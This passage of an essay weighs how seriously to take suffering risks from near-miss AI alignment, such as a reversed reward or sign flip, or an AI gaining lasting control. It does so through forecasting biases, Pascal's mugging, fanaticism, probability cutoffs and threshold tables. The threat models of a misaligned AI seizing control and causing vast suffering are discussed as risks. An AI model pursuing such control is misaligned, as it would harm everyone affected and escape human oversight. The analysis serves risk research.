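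Gloor himself makes the skeptics' point about specificity. He thinks extremely good futures are much more likely than extremely bad ones because a future civilization would want to bring the good ones about, whereas a very bad outcome requires things to go wrong and "do so in very specific ways." This argument is strongest for futures close to the worst possible. Gloor finds it reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad futures as about equally likely, and MisconfiguredMinds may be closer to the moderately bad ones, depending on how unhappy the minds are.

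Skeptics can also cite research on forecasting. According to *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work shows that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field, and that forecasts become much less accurate over longer periods. Overestimation would be a reason to lower risk estimates, but the inaccuracy of long-range forecasts is only a reason to trust them less, since they can be too low as easily as too high.

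Some of these writers try to correct for their own pessimism. Gloor estimated that a nearly ideal future is about 40 times less likely than a much less happy one. His original figure was closer to 100, but he moderated it because other people were more optimistic. He also listed evidence that might raise his odds of some kind of utopia to as much as 10%, such as many countries outlawing factory farming within a few decades, largely for non-economic reasons.

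### Why the estimates may be too low

People also have reasons to avoid thinking about s-risks. One commenter on *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* says they avoid the subject because past trauma related to pain makes it hard for them to think about it clearly, and suspects that a few alignment researchers do the same. Baumann adds that working toward a utopia is more inspiring than working to prevent a disaster, and that wishful thinking may lead people to dismiss dangers they find depressing. He notes that optimism and pessimism biases both exist, and doesn't claim to know which has more effect here.

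Daniel thinks people underestimate unprecedented events because they have no example to recall. He found these ideas too speculative at first himself. He argues that s-risks require only a few assumptions beyond those behind worries about extinction from AI, mainly that software could be sentient. He accepts that deliberate evil is perhaps the least plausible cause, and gives more weight to accidents and conflict. In one accident he describes, which is close to a near miss, developers might create simple digital minds that could suffer but had little ability to communicate it, so nobody would notice.

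Alignment researchers have a personal stake in a different conclusion, because some of their work could make the future worse if near misses are a serious danger. In an online discussion of this possibility, one person who worked on AI safety wrote that people who had spent a lot of time on it, including the commenter, were probably biased toward believing that the work does more good than harm. Byrnes, who compared alignment to throwing a dart, began his contribution to the same discussion by disclosing a conflict of interest.

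According to Gloor, the people who first studied s-risks had strong moral reasons to do so but knew less than alignment researchers about how AI systems work, and alignment researchers had mostly left the subject to others. Few alignment researchers worry about near misses, but this is weak evidence that the danger is small, because many of them may never have examined it.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that people misjudge s-risks by considering scenarios one at a time. If an outcome could happen in ten independent ways, each with a one in 1,000 chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 1%. The essay's examples include factory farming on a cosmic scale, permanent dictatorship and digital minds that suffer while doing useful work. It also points out that cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before, so an s-risk would only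 require existing mechanisms to operate on a larger scale.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to s-risks as a group. A chance of permanent dictatorship doesn't make a near miss more likely. Applying the same argument to near misses would mean counting the separate ways an almost aligned AI could go badly wrong, such as a reversed reward, a faulty proxy for happiness or a definition that leaves out some minds. That list is shorter, and evidence against one item, such as good checks for reversed rewards, gives little reason to doubt the others.

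The winner's curse is the best documented of these biases because Gloor describes the exact procedure that would produce it. But it inflates numerical estimates, and suffering-focused writers have published few of them. Their most careful guide already says that the worst outcomes are much less likely than extinction. Skeptics would do better to challenge the claim that such unlikely outcomes should guide what people do.

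### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

That claim usually rests on expected value, the standard tool for choosing under uncertainty. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an introductory essay, explains that this method weights the value of each possible result by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $10,000 has an expected value of −$100, so a $50 repair that removes the risk is worth buying. By the same reasoning, a disaster a million times as bad as another deserves more attention even if it is a thousand times less likely.

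Expected-value reasoning becomes problematic when the stakes have no limit. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's version of Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $100 and promises to pay back an infinite amount tomorrow. If there is any chance that the stranger is telling the truth, handing over the money has the higher expected value, yet almost everyone thinks that paying would be foolish.

The St. Petersburg game is an older puzzle that doesn't involve a liar. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many outcomes, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would give up everything they owned to play, even though they would have a 50% chance of getting only $2 back.

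Skeptics say that worrying about sign flips is the same mistake as paying a stranger who claims to be God and threatens enormous harm unless they get $5. The LessWrong commenter who put the chance of a catastrophic sign flip at under one in a million said they would also give the stranger's claim roughly one-in-a-million odds. They found it hard to justify a lower figure for the stranger's claim, because few people could make a million statements of that kind and be wrong only once, but they still wouldn't pay.

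Another commenter replied that people have a separate reason to refuse muggers, since paying encourages more threats. Checking code for a sign error doesn't encourage bugs. The skeptic answered that they would also ignore a sincere believer who warned them of infinite punishment, even though nobody would be exploiting them. But unlike the mugger's threat and the believer's punishment, a sign error has already happened once, on a small scale, at a leading AI company.

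Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) explains why precedents and other evidence matter so much. Anyone can invent a claim with enormous stakes, such as that everyone in the future will have to listen to Christmas carols forever. Thorstad would readily put the probability of that example below 10^−100. Strong claims about the far future compete with one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. He objects to writers who respond to doubts about such a claim by giving it a 1% chance without new evidence, then relying on the enormous stakes to make it important.

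He adds that they can't do this repeatedly. An argument about near misses might assume that software can suffer, that one AI will gain lasting control and that it will spread through space. Giving each assumption a 10% chance instead of defending it reduces the expected harm a thousandfold.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticized, replied that his 1% was only an illustration. He argued that an unlikely danger can still have high expected stakes, so anyone dismissing it must argue that its probability is negligible, not merely that the case for it is inconclusive. He also rejected the comparison with the carols, which he considers far less credible than the claims he was defending.

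For near misses, both have a point. An opposite error could conceivably make an AI built for cruelty kind, but that possibility wouldn't cancel the danger because far more developers are trying to build kind AIs. Developers really are trying to give AIs human values, and they make mistakes in doing so, which makes near misses much more credible than the carols. None of this shows that their probability is 1%, or even one in 10,000.

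### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, people will face situations in which they are very likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death. The idea is called Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Bernoulli suggested it in 1714 to solve the St. Petersburg puzzle.

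It requires a cutoff, and Thorstad lists three that scholars have recommended. They differ enormously:

| Who | Ignore anything less likely than | About as likely as | Ignores a 1 in 30,000 risk? | Ignores a 1 in 10 million risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 1 in 100,000 | 17 heads in a row | No | Yes |
| Borel | 1 in a million | 20 heads in a row | No | Yes |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 51 heads in a row | No | No |

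The higher of the two LessWrong estimates for a sign flip is above even Condorcet's cutoff, the highest one. The lower estimate is below Borel's cutoff but probably far above Monton's. To dismiss near misses, a skeptic therefore needs a fairly high cutoff and a fairly low estimate, as well as the principle that tiny probabilities don't count.

Everyday behavior suggests that one in a million is too high a cutoff for ignoring risks. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt. But *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that wearing a seat belt is a small sacrifice. The example doesn't show that people should make arbitrarily large sacrifices at the same odds whenever the stakes are high enough.

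A cutoff also makes the answer depend on how someone describes the possibilities, an objection Barrington (2022) raises in *Deontological decision theory*. If the chance of a worse-than-extinction near miss is one in 100,000 and the cutoff is one in a million, the danger counts when considered as a whole. But a skeptic who divides it into 100 equally likely kinds of near miss, each with a chance of one in ten million, can ignore all of them, even though the danger hasn't changed. The observation that things must go wrong in specific ways to produce very bad outcomes can easily lead to this error, because any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail.

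Ignoring every small probability would make no sense, because in a fair lottery with ten million tickets, each result has a chance of one in ten million. Supporters of discounting small probabilities therefore need a rule for which ones to ignore. One proposal, tail discounting, ignores only the extreme ends of the range from the worst result to the best. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule will either let tiny probabilities of huge payoffs dominate decisions again or lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

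### The case for taking them seriously

Some philosophers accept that a tiny chance of something extreme enough can outweigh a certain but modest result. They call this view fanaticism, a neutral technical term in this debate. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) states it for bad outcomes as well as good ones. On the version for bad outcomes, however bad an outcome is, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

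Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defends the view by arguing that rejecting it has implausible consequences. One of his arguments, adapted here to harm, proceeds in small steps. Suppose that 1,000 people will certainly suffer a serious injury. Most people would consider a 99% chance of 10,000 such injuries worse, because there are ten times as many injuries and the probability is barely lower. Lowering the probability by another 1% of its value and multiplying the injuries by ten again looks worse still. After 1,375 steps, the probability is about one in a million and the number of injuries has more than 1,300 digits. If every step makes things worse, this tiny chance is worse than the certain injury of 1,000 people.

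Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps. According to a summary of Wilkinson's paper, there must then be two almost equal probabilities where an astronomical amount at the lower one counts for less than a minuscule amount at the higher one. That makes decisions absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. But the argument needs amounts far larger than the universe could hold, so it shows less about real decisions, where the stakes are enormous but limited.

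In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to weigh such prospects has one of three problems. A reckless theory lets minute chances of something enormous override everything else. A timid theory rules out even a minute increase in risk for an enormous gain. On the third kind of theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. They also describe versions of recklessness and timidity for bad outcomes. A reckless person would accept a serious and certain harm to avoid a minute chance of a near miss, while a timid person would let the near miss become vastly worse in return for a minute reduction in its probability.

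Another way to resist fanaticism is to limit how much any outcome can count. Past a certain point, additional suffering would make almost no difference to how bad a future was. Decisions today could then depend on how much suffering there had been in ancient Egypt, because that suffering would count toward the limit. Wilkinson considers this dependence on remote events another serious drawback. The philosopher Petra Kosonen found that people who measure the value of a future by adding up everyone's welfare, but limit how much the total can count, will sometimes have to choose an option that is better for nobody and worse for some.

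A summary of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position, permissivism, on which some of these options have no ranking. On this view, someone who devotes a career to preventing near misses and someone who ignores them may both be reasonable.

Baumann also takes a middle position, concluding that worst cases deserve a moderate share of attention. He sees "a fine line" between taking expected value seriously and falling for Pascal's reasoning, and he is unsure how much of the expected future suffering lies in worst cases rather than ordinary ones. His caution seems sensible, since every known rule for handling tiny probabilities has serious drawbacks.

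### Tomasik's threshold

Tomasik's crude threshold of one in a million for a sign flip assumes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. More generally, if *s* is the default share, which is the most that an AI opposed to suffering could remove, *m* is the share that a near miss would produce and *p* is its probability, the near miss outweighs the benefit when *p* × *m* is greater than *s*. The threshold is therefore *s*/*m*. It depends heavily on the default, which Tomasik introduces with "say" and doesn't defend:

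| Default share of possible suffering | Threshold for a sign flip | Threshold for a near miss with a thousandth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

The first two rows would reassure a skeptic who puts the chance of a sign flip at one in ten million, but the third would not. The threshold falls as the default future looks safer, because a well-meaning AI would have less suffering left to prevent. The millionth refers to a share of suffering, not to the chance of a sign flip, which Tomasik doesn't estimate.

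According to the essay on Reducing Suffering, the result depends on how much worse things can get. Most futures contain very few paperclips compared with the number an AI could make. If a paperclip maker's goal flipped, it would destroy only the few that existed, so someone who loved paperclips would lose almost nothing. Suffering is also rare compared with its possible maximum, but people want less of it, so an error can do far more harm than success can do good.

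Tomasik still suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good, at least among people who can research questions like this one. He is less sure that anyone should write it explicitly into an AI's goals. His calculation assigns no value to happiness, which is why its threshold is so low.

### How much happiness counts

Suppose an attempt at alignment has a 30% chance of producing the best possible future, worth 1. It has a small chance of producing a near miss, and otherwise ends in a wide miss worth 0. The attempt is worth making unless the near miss is so likely and so bad that it outweighs the 30% chance of success. The break-even probability depends on how much worse the maximum of suffering is than the best future is good:

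| How many times as bad the worst future is as the best is good | Sign flip outweighs success above | Near miss with a thousandth of the suffering outweighs success above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Never |
| 100 | 0.3% | Never |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 30% |
| 300 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

The figures in the first column are roughly those people have proposed. Someone who considers happiness and suffering equally important would use 1. Gloor suggests that a view becomes suffering-focused in practice when it treats preventing extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the greatest happiness. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* would accept one second of extreme suffering in return for ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of about 300 million, but says that the figure changes a lot from one imagined case to another.

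If the chance of a sign flip is 1 in 30,000, trying to align AI remains worthwhile unless the ratio exceeds 9,000, so most people, including many with mildly suffering-focused views, would still favor trying. At a ratio of 300 million, a one-in-a-billion risk is enough to reverse the decision, and almost no evidence about AI could bring the estimate that low. The same author wrote elsewhere that, leaving probabilities aside, work on s-risks beats work on other existential risks by a factor of 10^12, so a tenfold difference in likelihood hardly matters.

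This is the strongest evidence for the skeptics' charge, since a weight that large makes the probability almost irrelevant. But the weight comes from a moral judgment, not an error about the odds, so a skeptic who wants to change this person's mind has to argue about ethics. Gloor adds that happiness and suffering have no natural units, so a ratio means little until someone says which experiences it compares.

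Even people who give happiness and suffering equal weight in a single life might use a ratio above 1 for whole futures. Gloor points out that many people want a good future to include freedom, variety and contact with reality, which take effort to provide. A bad future can do without them, so more of what people consider bad may fit into the same space. The table also assumes that a wide miss is worth 0. If a wide miss would contain a lot of suffering, as Gloor expects, successful alignment would prevent that suffering too, and the thresholds would be higher.

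### What prevention costs

The risk of a sign flip can justify precautions at much lower odds than it would take to justify not attempting alignment. Suppose the chance of a sign flip is 1 in 30,000 and a precaution removes 90% of it, lowering the chance by 3 in 100,000. For someone who uses a ratio of 1, the precaution is worth taking if it reduces the chance of successful alignment by less than that. An extra hour spent reading code would easily meet that condition.

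Yudkowsky's proposal to keep a full description of human values out of early systems might lower the chance of success more than code review would. If it lowered that chance by one percentage point, only people with a ratio above about 330 would find it worthwhile. If the chance of a sign flip were one in ten million, the ratio would have to be above 110,000. Skeptics and suffering-focused writers could therefore agree about code review, whatever they thought of the odds of a sign flip, and still disagree about Yudkowsky's proposal.

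*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* suggests that preventing the worst outcomes may be easier than fully solving alignment, just as it is much easier at a shooting range to avoid hitting the people nearby than to hit the center of the target. DiGiovanni also suggests that prevention may be easier, and that extra effort could achieve more because so few people work on the problem.

But the benefit of a precaution also depends on whether it works. Gloor concedes that reducing s-risks requires predicting how a drastically changed world will behave, which goes far beyond what forecasters have shown they can do. If a research project has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a precaution that works, its expected benefit is a thousandth of what the calculation above suggests. Gloor thinks the most dependable way to influence the distant future is through the goals of the first powerful AIs, because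 agents tend to keep pursuing their goals as circumstances change. Shaping those goals requires knowing how the systems work, and he acknowledges that it may be too early to design specific safeguards.

Gloor also gives people with other moral views a reason to help. He thinks they should avoid doing great harm to what others care about if they can do so without giving up too much. He compares them to parents who want many children and have a responsibility to take reasonable precautions so that no child ends up predictably unhappy.
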